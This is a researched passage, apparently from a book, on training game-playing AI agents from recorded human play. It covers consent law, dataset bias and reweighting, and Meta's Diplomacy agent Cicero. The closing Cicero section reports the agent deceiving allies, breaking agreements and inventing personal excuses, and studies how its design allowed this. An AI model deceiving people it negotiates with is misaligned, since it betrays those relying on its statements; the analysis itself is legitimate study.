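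People can object when a company uses their data on the basis of legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Campaigners argue that companies use this right as a substitute for asking for consent. A complaint against Twitter published by Privacy-Web alleges that the company acted as if users had only a right to object, when it should have asked for their consent. Ireland's regulator persuaded the company, by then called X, to stop training its Grok model on some European users' public posts, according to Fortune's *Europe's privacy watchdogs tell AI companies what they must do* (2024).

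Regulators differ in how they treat the use of people's data for AI. Mondaq's *Web scraping for AI training in France* reports that some national authorities want prior consent for scraping, while France's doesn't. Arnal writes in *AI at Risk in the EU* that Britain quickly accepted legitimate interests as a basis for Meta's training on its users' public data, while the EU took months to issue an opinion under nearly the same law.

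The fullest guidance so far on footage that developers take from the web is *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted this draft in July and took comments until October 30. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, the EDPB considers consent generally unworkable for scraping at scale and says companies that rely on legitimate interests should let people opt out before collection begins. NVIDIA's team described no such opt-out for the 818 creators whose footage was used for NitroGen.

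The draft also applies to companies that reuse a dataset someone else scraped, according to Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026). The draft may not cover an agent like NitroGen, which outputs joystick movements and isn't clearly generative AI. The GDPR itself isn't limited to generative AI and applies to any use of personal data within its scope.

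### noyb's complaint against Ubisoft

A complaint about ordinary telemetry could affect how much play data studios hold. In April 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to Austria's regulator about the French game company Ubisoft. A player had found that Ubisoft's single-player game Far Cry Primal wouldn't start without an internet connection. He examined its traffic and found that it contacted outside servers 150 times in ten minutes.

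Ubisoft said that the connection confirmed he owned the game. noyb replied that he had bought it through Steam, an online shop that already checks ownership, and argued that Ubisoft had no lawful basis for collecting the rest of the data. noyb said the fine could be as high as €92 million.

These are one side's allegations, and rulings on noyb's complaints often take years. France's regulator would normally lead on a case against a French company, which adds another step. If regulators agree that a studio can't collect such data merely because someone started a game, the studio would also have less data to train AI on, although the complaint isn't about AI training.

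### Players who are children

US federal law gives special protection only to children under 13. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule, a service that is aimed at children or knows a user is under 13 needs a parent's verifiable consent to collect the child's personal information, including recordings of their face or voice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended the rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

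A company now needs separate consent from a parent before it discloses a child's data to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC explained that disclosure to train or develop AI is not integral. A studio that wants to send a ten-year-old's headset chat to an AI company for training must therefore get a parent's consent for that specifically. The amended rule also covers voiceprints and forbids companies from keeping children's data indefinitely.

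Teenagers aged 13 and over get none of this, although many of them play online. Twitch admits them with a parent's involvement, and Bleeding Edge was rated for their age group. The GDPR is somewhat stricter. Online services that rely on consent need a parent's approval for anyone under 16, though each country may lower that age to as young as 13. Companies that rely on legitimate interests instead must give particular weight to children's rights.

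Companies could also leave out minors' data. Meta limited its training on public posts in Europe to adults' data, according to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house. A similar rule for games would exclude accounts registered to minors but miss children who gave a false age or played on a parent's account.

### Other people in the recording

The setting a streamer chooses for a channel also determines whether Amazon may train on viewers' messages in its chat, regardless of the viewers' own settings. Pandiscia alleges in the complaint that the companies' systems are "incapable of obtaining" everyone's consent (Insider Gaming, 2026).

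Asking everyone in a match would be possible but could leave very little data. Suppose each player independently agrees with probability p. All eight players in a Bleeding Edge match would then agree with probability p⁸:

| Share of players who agree | Matches in which all eight agree | Expected number out of 60,986 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | about 26,000 |
| 50% | 0.4% | about 240 |
| 20% | 0.0003% | fewer than one |

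Friends tend to make the same choice, so the real losses would be smaller. A studio could avoid most of them by offering a separate queue for recorded matches, so that people who agree to recording play together. MineRL's server worked similarly, because everyone who joined had consented first.

Developers can also collect less from people who haven't agreed by dropping the voice channel, covering names and chat, and using only the consenting player's inputs as action labels. Opponents' movements would still be visible, but strangers would find it hard to link them to a person without names.

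### The studio's rights in the footage

A gameplay video also contains the studio's art, music and characters, and a player can't license those to anyone. Most studios tolerate such videos because they advertise the game. Under its *Streaming Guideline*, Sega generally won't ask for the removal of videos that follow its rules, but it reserves the right to demand it.

Permission to post a video may not cover training a model on it. *A Legal Perspective* (Wagner and Spensberger, 2026) lists game content and personal data among the legal problems with Twitch's plan. Even if every streamer agreed, Amazon might still need licences from thousands of studios or an exception in copyright law. Google DeepMind licensed the commercial games it used for SIMA 2, and MIRA's developers had Epic's permission.

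A studio's permission can't replace the player's. Epic can license the look of a Rocket League stadium, but it doesn't own the players' voices. Data brokers that promise "licensed" gameplay need both permissions, and a buyer should ask for evidence of each.

### Deletion after training

By the time a player asks for a recording to be removed, other people may have downloaded copies. The platform can delete its own copy and take the recording out of its training data, but it has much less control over the downloaded copies. NitroGen's published dataset shows how easily such copies can spread.

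Removing data from a trained model is harder still. Twitch's licence for recorded and live video ends when a creator deletes the content, with some exceptions, and according to Pandiscia's complaint, AI training isn't one of them. But deleting a Twitch video or a Medal clip doesn't change models already trained on it. The EDPB acknowledges in its draft that developers can't easily make a model unlearn something, and Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) criticises the board for not always adjusting its requirements to reflect this.

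A developer could remove a recording's influence by retraining the agent without it, but for OpenAI's Minecraft policy this would cost about $155,000 each time, at a dollar per processor-hour. If the developer knew which recordings came from whom, it could collect removal requests and retrain a few times a year. It could also divide the data among 20 separately trained networks and retrain only the one that had used the recording. Each network would then learn from a twentieth of the data, so the combined agent might play worse.

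One clip among billions probably changes a model very little, so retraining for a single request would often be disproportionate. This argument is weaker where one person supplied much of the data, as with NitroGen's rarer games.

Regulators can order a company to destroy a model. In 2022 the FTC required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any algorithms it had built with data its diet app had collected illegally from children. A company that could lose a model this way has a strong reason to get permission before training.

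### The case for using data by default

Platforms can make a reasonable case for the opt-out. Their services cost money to run, and many users pay nothing. A record of someone steering a car in a game is far less sensitive than a medical file, and anyone who objects can opt out.

Minton was also right that such defaults are common. Anthropic moved Claude.ai from opt-in to opt-out in 2025 (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). YouTube creators can't opt out of Google's own training at all, according to Windows Central's *If it was opt in ... nobody would opt-in* (2026), so Twitch gives its streamers more control than its main competitor does.

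Paying each person wouldn't change much either. Google reportedly pays the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for training rights. Between 3.2 and 6.9 million people stream on Twitch each month, so a deal of that size would give each of them roughly $9 to $19 a year. Few people would stream for that, but a platform could use the money to offer something in return, such as fewer adverts.

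How sensitive the data is depends on what the platform records. Sensitivity is low for Unity's playtime totals and mostly low for button presses, but it is high for a stream that shows a teenager's face and bedroom, which was the Dutch regulator's objection. A platform that argues its data has low sensitivity should train on the inputs and the game footage and leave out the webcam and microphone.

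The weakest part of the case is the opt-out itself, which many streamers may not know about. Pandiscia's complaint says that Twitch sent no email and showed no pop-up. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 streamers would refuse if asked, but only 200 of the 1,000 hear about the setting:

| | Would refuse | Would agree |
|---|---|---|
| Heard about it | 180 turn it off | 20 leave it on |
| Didn't hear about it | 720 leave it on | 80 leave it on |

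In a hypothetical example, the platform could report that 820 of 1,000 streamers (82%) left the setting on, although 88% of those 820 would have refused if asked. Minton's own prediction implies an even higher share of refusals. A single pop-up with two equally prominent buttons would show how many people really agree.

### What Borderlands Science did differently

Players sometimes agree when asked. Borderlands Science is a free puzzle added to the shooting game Borderlands 3 in April 2020. Players find it in an arcade booth in the laboratory of the game's resident scientist, and they can continue the main game without playing it. In an introductory video, the studio, Gearbox, explained that players' solutions would help researchers map the microbes in the human gut.

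Each puzzle shows 7 to 20 columns of coloured bricks. The colours stand for the four building blocks of genetic code, and players insert a limited number of gaps so that matching bricks line up. Researchers treated the solutions as votes on where a computer had made mistakes in aligning nearly a million microbial sequences.

By May 2023, 4.45 million players had visited the booth. More than 4 million of them, or about 90%, had finished a ten-minute tutorial and at least one real puzzle, according to Sarrazin-Gendron, Ghasemloo Gheidari and colleagues (2024), in *Improving microbial phylogeny with citizen science within a mass-market video game*. For an earlier alignment game by some of the same researchers, built around the science rather than set inside a popular game, the reported figure was about 10%.

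The 90% covers only people who walked up to the booth, and many Borderlands players never did. Those who took part helped medical research and earned rewards in the main game, while Twitch asked its streamers to help Amazon and offered them nothing new. The puzzles also recorded only where players put the gaps, which reveals far less about a person than a stream does.

A studio could still copy the arrangement to train agents. It could offer an optional arena, tell players before they enter who will use the recordings and for what, and leave the rest of the game unrecorded. Gearbox's players supplied more than 135 million solved puzzles this way, so a studio can ask first and still collect a large dataset. The data may be less representative, though, because players who choose to enter a recorded arena can differ from those who don't.

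## Whose play is recorded on the PLAICraft server and beyond

The University of British Columbia in Canada runs PLAICraft, a Minecraft server where anyone who signs up can play for free in a web browser. A research group at the university records what players see, hear, say and press because it wants to train agents that can talk and play with people.

The people recorded in a dataset like this can differ from the people an agent will deal with. Players aren't representative of the whole public, and the players who get recorded aren't typical of all players. A few people may also supply most of the hours, and the agent may affect people quite unlike those it learned from.

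### How PLAICraft records its players

In PLAICraft, Minecraft runs on a rented computer in an Amazon data centre and is streamed to the player's browser, so everyone uses the same version of the game and the same recording software. The software saves video at 30 frames a second, records the player's microphone and the game's sound as separate tracks, and logs key presses and mouse movements up to 100 times a second, all with matching timestamps (He, Wojciechowska and colleagues, *PLAICraft*, 2025). If the player switches to another window, the session ends.

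The microphone stays on throughout, and players can hear each other when their characters are close together, with voices fading over distance. Software transcribes their speech, and a language model labels each stretch of conversation, for example by whether one player is teaching another. Most of the datasets described so far don't include speech between players.

All the players share one world, which the researchers had not reset since it opened, so buildings and belongings remain between sessions. About ten players built a shared base over a year. Nobody assigns the players tasks. They form teams, are warier of other teams than of their own, and occasionally steal or wreck things, although moderators watch the server around the clock and ban people who misbehave.

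The university's ethics board approved the study as minimal risk, according to *Embodied AI*, a page by the research group PLAI. Participants consent before they play, and a guardian consents for a child. The researchers planned to publish recordings only after reviewing them for privacy and giving participants a chance to withdraw. They acknowledge that voices make full anonymity difficult.

### A few people supply most of the hours

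The server recorded over 13,300 hours of play from 18,117 people, an average of 44 minutes each. But the median participant played one session of about four minutes, so half the participants left before they could have done much more than walk around and break a few blocks.

For the public release, the researchers applied a cutoff of five hours of play:

| | People | Hours | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
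| In the release | 232 | 5,525 | 23.8 hours |
| Everyone else | 17,885 | about 7,800 | 26 minutes |

About 1.3% of the participants thus supply about 42% of the hours. The cutoff suits the group's purpose, because a four-minute visit contains little teamwork and nothing that tests long-term memory. But people who stay for five hours probably like Minecraft, don't mind being recorded and haven't been banned.

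The cutoff probably removed beginners in particular. He and colleagues recruited mainly through YouTube, TikTok, advertisements and posters, and the Minecraft fans who came this way usually played the longest. In one semester, students on a university course could also earn extra credit by playing, but most were beginners and didn't play for long. An agent trained on the release would therefore see little of how newcomers behave.

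Playing time is uneven outside research too. The consultancy Bain found in a survey for its *Gaming Report* that the most active 20% of players account for almost 60% of all playing time, so on average they each play about six times as much as the other players. Behaviour cloning normally gives every frame equal weight, so a player who is recorded for six times as long has six times the influence on the policy.

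This can unbalance a dataset that has equal numbers of people from each group. Ballou, in *Multi-platform Trace Data Reveal Demographic Differences in Video Game Play*, analysed play logs from 3,768 adults in the United States and Britain. A typical woman in the sample played 5.2 hours a week and a typical man 8.1. If a developer recorded equal numbers of men and women with those habits, women would supply

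5.2 / (5.2 + 8.1) = 39% of the hours

A developer could correct for this by dividing each frame's weight by the number of hours its player recorded, so that every person counts equally. But in the full PLAICraft dataset, half the weight would then go to people who stayed for about four minutes or less. The agent would learn far more about players' first few minutes in Minecraft than about longer tasks such as building a base, so the right balance depends on what the agent is for.

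Some datasets don't allow the correction. In the Unity playtime data, Zendle and colleagues couldn't follow a person from one game to another, so someone who played three games would look like three players. NitroGen's developers know that their videos came from 818 creators and could weight each creator equally.

### What PLAICraft's players report about themselves

PLAICraft's participants can choose to state their age, gender and experience of Minecraft, but He and colleagues don't guarantee that the answers are accurate. Participants judge their own experience, so it is a more subjective measure than a chess rating. The first 200 hours released came from three people who played on the same team: a man of 49 who described his experience as "Regular", a woman of 37 who chose "Amateur", and a boy of nine who chose "Pro".

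Some PLAICraft players may be younger than their recorded ages. *Friends FTW! Friendship, Collaboration and Competition in Halo* (2012) reports a survey of players of the shooting game Halo: Reach, in which a suspiciously large number gave their age as exactly 18. The researchers presumed that younger players were avoiding the need for a parent's consent. PLAICraft also asks for a guardian's consent, so some of its younger participants may have overstated their age for the same reason, in which case nobody would have asked their guardians.

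Another difficulty is that the three players share a team. Friends pick up each other's habits, and on this server they also play among the same buildings, so the 232 people in the larger release may provide less variety than 232 strangers would.

### Who plays games

The best-known figures on players come from the Entertainment Software Association (ESA), the trade body for American games companies. Its US survey found that 67% of Americans play, and that players averaged 37 years old and 47% were female, according to GamesBeat's *Average age of gamers hits 37 while 67% of Americans play*. Its global survey of 24,216 people in 22 countries who play at least an hour a week found an average age of 41, according to gamedevreports' *ESA: Global Video Games Report 2025*.

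The two averages differ partly because the US survey includes children as young as five, while the global one starts at 16. The surveys also have different figures for the share of US players who are women. *Viral study finds most American gamers are 65 and older*, a news story whose headline is hard to believe, reports that the share was 52% in the global survey. In South Africa the figure was 58%.

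The ESA's members benefit from the impression that everyone plays games, which is a reason for some caution about its findings. Circana, which sells market research to the industry, also found an older audience than many people would expect. Free Malaysia Today's *Which is the largest age group among US gamers?* (2024) reports Circana's finding that 37% of US players are 45 or over, a larger share than those aged 12 to 24.

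Individual games can have very different audiences. *Characterizing disruptions in online gaming behavior following software patches* (2022) surveyed 449 players of Dota 2, a competitive team game, recruited through Reddit, Twitter and Discord. Nearly nine in ten respondents had played for more than 1,000 hours. *Play With Me?* (2016) describes the players of several casual games made by Wooga, including the puzzle game Pearl's Peril.

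| Players | Who collected the figures | Female | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | ESA | 47% | Average 37 |
| 22 countries | ESA | 48% | Average 41 |
| Dota 2 | University researchers | 1.6% | 96% are 18 to 34 |
| Pearl's Peril | Researchers with access to Wooga's data | about 67% | A quarter are women of 55 or over |

The stereotype of the gamer as a competitive young man thus fits Dota 2 players well, but it is a poor description of players in general. Ballou traces it to the audience for early games and to studies with narrow samples. According to PC Gamer's *Older players less interested in competitive games, new study states*, a survey of more than 239,000 players by the consultancy Quantic Foundry found that interest in competitive games falls most steeply between the ages of 13 and 35, and that women's interest falls about 15 years earlier than men's.

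Developers who train agents have mostly recorded play that fits the stereotype. StarCraft II ladder matches, professional Counter-Strike and clips from Valorant are all competitive, and their players are probably much younger and more often male than players as a whole. A 60-year-old woman who plays Pearl's Peril every evening is unlikely to appear in any of the datasets described so far. Most of them come from PCs and consoles, although Circana found that 92% of American players use a phone or tablet.

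PLAICraft isn't competitive, but Minecraft still attracts a particular audience. In Bain's survey, a third of players aged 13 to 17 wanted open worlds made by users, compared with 15% or fewer of those aged 50 and over. The wording of a recruitment advertisement can narrow the audience further. Only 15% of players strongly identify as gamers, and 72% of female players don't identify as gamers at all, according to Microsoft Advertising's *Engaging the spectrum of today's players*. Microsoft sells advertising aimed at players who don't identify as gamers, so it has an interest in showing that other advertisers overlook them. Still, an appeal for "gamers" to help train an AI would probably miss many of these players.

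Careful recruitment doesn't fully solve this. For *Open Play* (Ballou et al., 2025), researchers paid participants about £12 an hour and used quotas so that the people they first approached roughly matched the national population in age, gender and ethnicity. The mix was different among those who qualified and agreed to share their play history. Men made up 62% of this final sample, 24% of participants reported ADHD, compared with about 6% of US adults, and 17% reported autism, compared with about 2%. The researchers could measure these differences because they had asked participants about themselves, but *Open Play* notes that detailed play logs often come with little information about the players.

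### How much the differences matter

Ballou's results also suggest that age and gender are weak predictors of how any one person plays. Demographic characteristics explained at most 5.4% of the variation in the behaviour he measured, so two women of the same age could easily differ more from each other than the average woman differs from the average man. A developer who balanced a dataset by age and gender could still get a narrow range of playing habits.

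But Ballou measured things such as how long people played, at what time of day and in which genres. He didn't look at how they behaved within a game, such as whether they shared food with a stranger. The differences between groups may be larger for some behaviour.

Sea Hero Quest, for example, is a phone game that tests how well people find their way. It was launched in 2016 for dementia research, with funding from Deutsche Telekom. The player memorises a map, then steers a boat through a series of checkpoints without it. *Global Determinants of Navigation Ability* (Coutrot et al., 2018) draws on data from more than 2.5 million players and compares the results of about 558,000 of them across 57 countries. Performance declined steadily with age. On average, players from richer countries did better, and men did better than women, though the gap between men and women was smaller in countries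 with greater gender equality.

A later study of 397,162 players in 38 countries, *Entropy of city street networks linked to future spatial navigation ability* (2022), found that people raised outside cities navigated better on average. People from cities with a regular street grid did relatively well on levels with a regular layout.

Such differences might only reflect how used people are to video games. To check, Coutrot and colleagues tested 49 people aged 18 to 35 both in the game and on the streets of London or Paris (*Virtual navigation tested on a mobile app is predictive of real-world wayfinding navigation performance*, 2019). People who did well in the game tended to do well on foot, even after the researchers accounted for gaming experience.

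The gap between men and women, however, was larger in the game, at 0.89 standard deviations compared with 0.59 on the streets. If scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen man would beat a randomly chosen woman 74% of the time in the game and 66% of the time on the streets. The game ranked people in roughly the right order but exaggerated the difference between men and women. An agent that used Sea Hero Quest's players as a guide to how pedestrians find their way would overestimate that difference.

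All this evidence concerns the one skill that the designers built the game to measure. It shows that who plays can change what a dataset contains, but it doesn't show how large the differences would be in cooperation or honesty. The sample of 49 young adults is also small.

### Reweighting and its limits

If a dataset contains too few people from some group, a developer can make each of them count for more. The usual weight for a group is

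w = share of the target population / share of the dataset

Suppose that 90% of the people recorded on a server are under 35, and that the agent will deal with equal numbers of younger and older people. On meeting a lost player, 40% of the younger people stop to help, and 70% of the older ones do. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Share of dataset | Share of target | Weight | Stop to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
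| Under 35 | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 40% |
| 35 and over | 10% | 50% | 5 | 70% |

If everyone contributes the same amount of play, a policy cloned from the raw data will help 43% of the time. Multiplying the loss for each frame by its weight raises this to 55%, the rate in the target population.

The correction makes the result less certain, because it leans heavily on a few people. A common estimate of how many equally weighted people would be as informative is

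n = (Σw)² / Σw²

For 100 people in these proportions, n is about 36. The ten older players now carry half the weight, so one unusually generous or rude player among them will noticeably change the agent.

If the dataset contains no older people, the weight would be 0.5 divided by zero. Giving more weight to the oldest of the younger players instead would only be a guess, so the developer has to record some older people.

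Including a few people from a group may not be enough either, because those who take part can differ from the rest. The 2022 Sea Hero Quest study excluded players over 70 because those who had chosen to play performed better than expected for their age. Giving them more weight would have made older people in general look like better navigators than they are. A 70-year-old who joins a Minecraft server and talks to strangers through a headset is probably just as unusual for that age.

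A developer also needs to know which group each player belongs to. PLAICraft players choose whether to give their age, and their answers are unchecked. NitroGen's videos don't include players' ages. Many of the traits that matter most for an agent's behaviour, such as patience, are even harder to record.

Developers could also keep the groups separate by giving the policy the player's age as an input, as Maia-2 does with chess ratings. They could then ask for a 70-year-old's behaviour. But a rating directly measures how well someone plays, whereas age may predict very little about how they play. The agent would imitate an average that fits few real 70-year-olds.

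### Testing whether the demonstrators change the agent

The chess networks show that an agent's behaviour varies with the skill of the players it copies. The effects of age, gender and nationality need to be tested separately, because a difference between two groups of players could disappear in training or be outweighed by other factors.

Researchers could use PLAICraft's recordings to test whether players' age affects the behaviour of an agent trained on their play. They could train the same network twice, once on play from people under 25 and once on equal hours from people over 40. People who didn't know which agent was which would then play alongside both, and the researchers could compare how often each agent answered a question, shared tools or wandered off. They would also need to train several agents on random mixtures of the same players. If those agents differed from each other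 as much as the two age-group agents did, age would not explain the result.

With 232 people, this would be difficult. If only ten of them were over 40 and two of those had played for 100 hours each, the "older" agent would mostly copy those two. The groups would also need similar levels of skill, or the test might only show that beginners play differently from experts.

### The people an agent will affect

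A developer has to decide whom a dataset should represent before anyone can judge whether it is representative. PLAICraft's researchers hope to build better computer-controlled characters (NPCs), and PLAI announced the project with the promise "No more dumb NPCs!" Long-playing Minecraft fans are a reasonable choice of demonstrators for a character on a Minecraft server, since they will spend the most time with it, but they are a worse choice if the character's job is to welcome newcomers.

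The group also expects to reuse its model designs for agents outside Minecraft, and General Intuition has already put a model trained on games into a robot that walks around an office. The robot might meet a cleaner who has never used a gamepad or a visitor who uses a wheelchair. Even a representative sample of the world's gamers would leave out the many people who don't play.

A robot need not learn to steer from everyone it meets. In a care home, it needs to predict how residents move and what frightens them, but it shouldn't move like them. Skilled players may be good people to copy for steering, while recordings of residents would be better for training the part of the system that predicts what they will do.

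People who can't demonstrate a task can still judge it. A resident who has never played a game can say whether the robot came too close, and a reward model can learn from that answer. A quiz about games, like the one BASALT's judges had to pass, would exclude most of the residents.

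## Diplomacy and Meta's Cicero

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres. Before each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, and then all submit their orders at once. A unit seldom advances without the support of another, which may belong to a different player, so players have to negotiate alliances to win. But promises aren't binding, and a player who takes 18 centres wins outright.

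Researchers can use the logs of online games to compare what players said with what they did. Meta trained an agent called Cicero on such logs, and Meta's *CICERO* (2022) announced it as the first to play Diplomacy at a human level.

### The webDiplomacy records

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues obtained 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy for *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). Of these games, 40,408 included messages between players, about 12.9 million messages in total.

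The site removed players' identities and ran software to redact personal information before handing over the files. In the paper's supplement, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) report that the software caught everything people had redacted by hand in 100 test games. They also state that only the paper's authors could use the messages, and only for that project, and that the messages would not become public. But in its *Request for proposals* (2022), Meta AI offered more than 40,000 games to outside researchers whose proposals it accepted.

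webDiplomacy told its users that it took part in AI research. Neither the paper nor its supplement describes asking the people who had written the messages. The players did get something in return, since Meta rebuilt the site's dated interface, which a co-owner told Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* had been very popular.

The messages also reflected the players' habits. In Brown and colleagues' count, 75% of the pronouns were masculine and 1% were feminine, and Cicero tended to call other players "he".

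### Relabelling the lies

A model that simply imitated these messages would learn to lie too. For example, a player about to invade Belgium may write that Belgium is safe, and the model would learn to do the same in that position. Meta therefore trained Cicero's dialogue model, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to write messages that fit a given plan. The plan, which the researchers called an intent, was a set of moves for the sender and the recipient.

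The old messages came without plans, so the researchers had to infer them. They couldn't use the moves that players eventually made, because some players had lied and others had changed their minds. Instead, they trained a second model to predict moves from the conversation, after removing the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest. To find those turns, they estimated how likely the next turn was to begin with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". (This would miss lies that nobody noticed.)

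They then labelled each message with the moves this second model predicted from the conversation up to that point, as if both players had just confirmed their orders. If a player wrote "I won't attack Belgium" and then attacked, the label would probably not include the attack. So the dialogue model could learn from a lie what an honest player with a different plan would have said.

Cicero's dialogue model learned from nearly all the messages in the data, including lies. The model that produced the labels was trained on a "truthful" subset, but *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes Cicero itself as trained on that subset.

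The researchers checked the labels against 194 messages that they had labelled by hand:

| Labelling method | Labels that contained the right moves |
|---|---|
| Basic model | 77% |
| Starting from a model already trained on the dialogue | 87% |
| Adding the imaginary confirmations | 93% |
| Removing the most dishonest turns | 97% |

Removing suspected lies thus corrected about eight of the 194 labels, fewer than either of the other changes.

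### Planning and filtering

During play, a planning program supplied the intent. It had to predict what six people would do, and a model trained only by behaviour cloning was too easily misled by their messages. An earlier agent, trained by self-play without human data on a version of the game without messages, did badly with several human players because it hadn't learned their conventions.

Meta's planner combined the two approaches. It assumed that each player wanted a high score but would stay fairly close to what people usually do:

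π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

Here τ(a) is the probability that a cloned policy gives to action a after reading the conversation, Q(a) is the player's expected score from that action, and a higher λ gives more weight to human habits. Suppose an ally has promised support. The cloned policy gives the ally an 80% chance of keeping their word and a 20% chance of attacking, and attacking would raise their expected score by 0.05, where 1 is the whole score for the game. The planner predicts an attack 29% of the time with λ at 0.1 and 97% of the time with λ at 0.01. Cicero considered a range of λ values because some opponents are more calculating than others.

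Cicero chose its own move by adding a small bonus for actions that fitted the conversation, equal to 0.003 × log τ(a). If the conversation made keeping a promise look 90% likely and breaking it 1% likely, the bonus for keeping it would be

0.003 × log(0.90 / 0.01) ≈ 0.0135

Cicero would break a promise if doing so gained it more than about 1.4 percentage points of the score, in a game where the average player gets 14%. Its past promises therefore affected its choice of move mainly when two moves were almost equally good.

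The dialogue model wrote candidate messages to fit the plan, and filters rejected many of them. In live games, 16 classifiers rejected 53% of the drafts as possible nonsense. Another filter removed messages that made Cicero's planned move seem less likely, though in a test it caught only 65% of real mismatches between message and move. A third filter was meant to stop Cicero from telling opponents where it would attack. When the choice of message mattered most, it compared eight drafts and discarded the three that were worst for Cicero's expected score.

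Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion who worked on the project, told Vice that such leaks "didn't matter", because Cicero did better even when it openly announced its attacks. The published test gives the third filter modest support. In 62% of the cases where experts preferred one message to another, they chose the one the filter had kept.

### The online league

Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of a webDiplomacy league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. It averaged 25.8% of the score, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. An agent that only imitated people would probably have done much worse. In simulations, one such agent averaged 4.5% against six copies of Cicero.

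Meta didn't tell Cicero's opponents that they were playing an AI until the research was over. In earlier experiments without messages, some people had tried to identify the agent so that they could attack it. One league player mentioned after a game that an account might be a bot, but nobody detected Cicero. When Meta told the players, it also asked for consent to publish their conversations. They could refuse publication, but they had already spent hours negotiating with Cicero.

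### Whether Cicero was honest

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The team's Reddit account, MetaAI_Official, added that Cicero might change its mind but did not intentionally lie. Goff told Vice that the model had to overcome "the density of human lying in the training data", and that the best human players also learn that lying is a poor strategy. Markus Zijlstra, another expert player on the project, makes the same argument in *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

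Park and colleagues read the published transcripts and concluded instead that Cicero had deceived other players. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on an attack in the North Sea, promised England support there, and later told Germany that England believed the promise. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. In another game, Cicero broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia.

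The design allowed this kind of behaviour, because Cicero made a new plan every time it sent or received a message. A hypothetical exchange shows how each message could match the plan and still leave England deceived:

| Event | Cicero's plan at that moment | What England believes |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero promises England support | Support England | Cicero will help |
| Germany offers a better deal | Help Germany attack England | Cicero will help |
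| Cicero accepts Germany's offer | Help Germany attack England | Cicero will help |
| All players submit orders | Help Germany attack England | Cicero has betrayed England |

A person who changed plans might warn England, or at least know that the promise was now false. Cicero's design did not require it to send a correction, and its filter against leaks would tend to block any it wrote.

Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero planned the attack with Germany before it reassured England. *We need to talk about Cicero* points out that the plan could in principle have switched to helping England and back again between messages. The transcripts don't show the plan behind each message, so they can't settle this. The essay considers such a switch absurd as a defence and judges Cicero by the effect of its words on other players. *Ethical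 Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also classifies Cicero as deceptive by its function, while accepting that its designers aimed for honesty.

Some of Cicero's statements had no plan behind them. The planner chose moves only for the current turn, and a model that imitated people filled in the later ones. Cicero's promises of long alliances therefore reflected what players usually do, without any calculation of whether it would keep them. Cicero also once explained a ten-minute breakdown by saying "I am on the phone with my gf". Intents covered only moves, so they couldn't prevent false statements about its personal life. Brown and colleagues knew the model invented such details, which were common in players' chat, and blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce them.

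Meta's claim was therefore accurate about what Cicero was built to do when it sent a message about the current turn, but misleading about how it treated its allies, who needed to know what it would do when the turn ended.

### Measuring persuasion and deception

A few transcripts can't show how often Cicero misled people. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 new games in which two to four paid human players faced copies of Cicero and knew that some opponents were AI. Players entered their intended moves before negotiating, and marked which of their own messages were lies and which messages from others they thought were lies.

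Software extracted promised moves from the messages and counted a commitment as broken if the sender's final orders didn't include the promised move. It counted persuasion as successful if a player made a suggested move that they hadn't planned.

| Measure | Cicero to humans | Humans to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with a broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages that the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
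| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |

By this count, Cicero broke commitments half as often as people did. But in a test, only about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were real, and the software missed broader deceptions such as a false offer of alliance. The players' suspicions aren't a good measure either. They knew they were facing bots, and correctly identified only five of the 45 lies that people told each other.

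People also lied more often to Cicero. They marked 5.3% of their messages to it as lies (273 of 5,151), compared with 2.0% of their messages to other humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players expected Cicero not to hold grudges. Recordings of people playing against an AI may therefore contain more lying than recordings of people playing each other.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but mostly through its choice of moves. In 180 further games between copies of Cicero, the best form of communication added an estimated 0.2 supply centres, and the true effect could have been zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. These results suggest that Cicero's victories are weak evidence that honesty wins at Diplomacy, because an agent with such strong tactics might have won with many styles of negotiation. However, games between copies of Cicero don't show how useful talking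 is with people.

The changes to the training data and the added planner made individual messages fit the plan better. Before filtering, experts judged 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a model trained on dialogue alone. But Meta didn't train Cicero to keep a plan once someone was relying on it. The designers could have penalised it for breaking a promise, or made it tell its ally when its plan changed, though either might have made it lose some games. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* describes a stricter approach, in which agents agree on joint moves through binding contracts. Ordinary Diplomacy has no such contracts, so records of human games contain no examples of them.

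### Language models at the Diplomacy table

Newer agents can play without the specialised training Meta gave Cicero. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) introduced software that lets any language model negotiate and submit orders in the full game, and found that larger models generally played better. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) ran matches with and without the negotiation phase, using models such as GPT-4o and o1. Comparing the two kinds of match helps separate a model's skill at planning moves from the effect of its negotiating, which Cicero's league results could not do.

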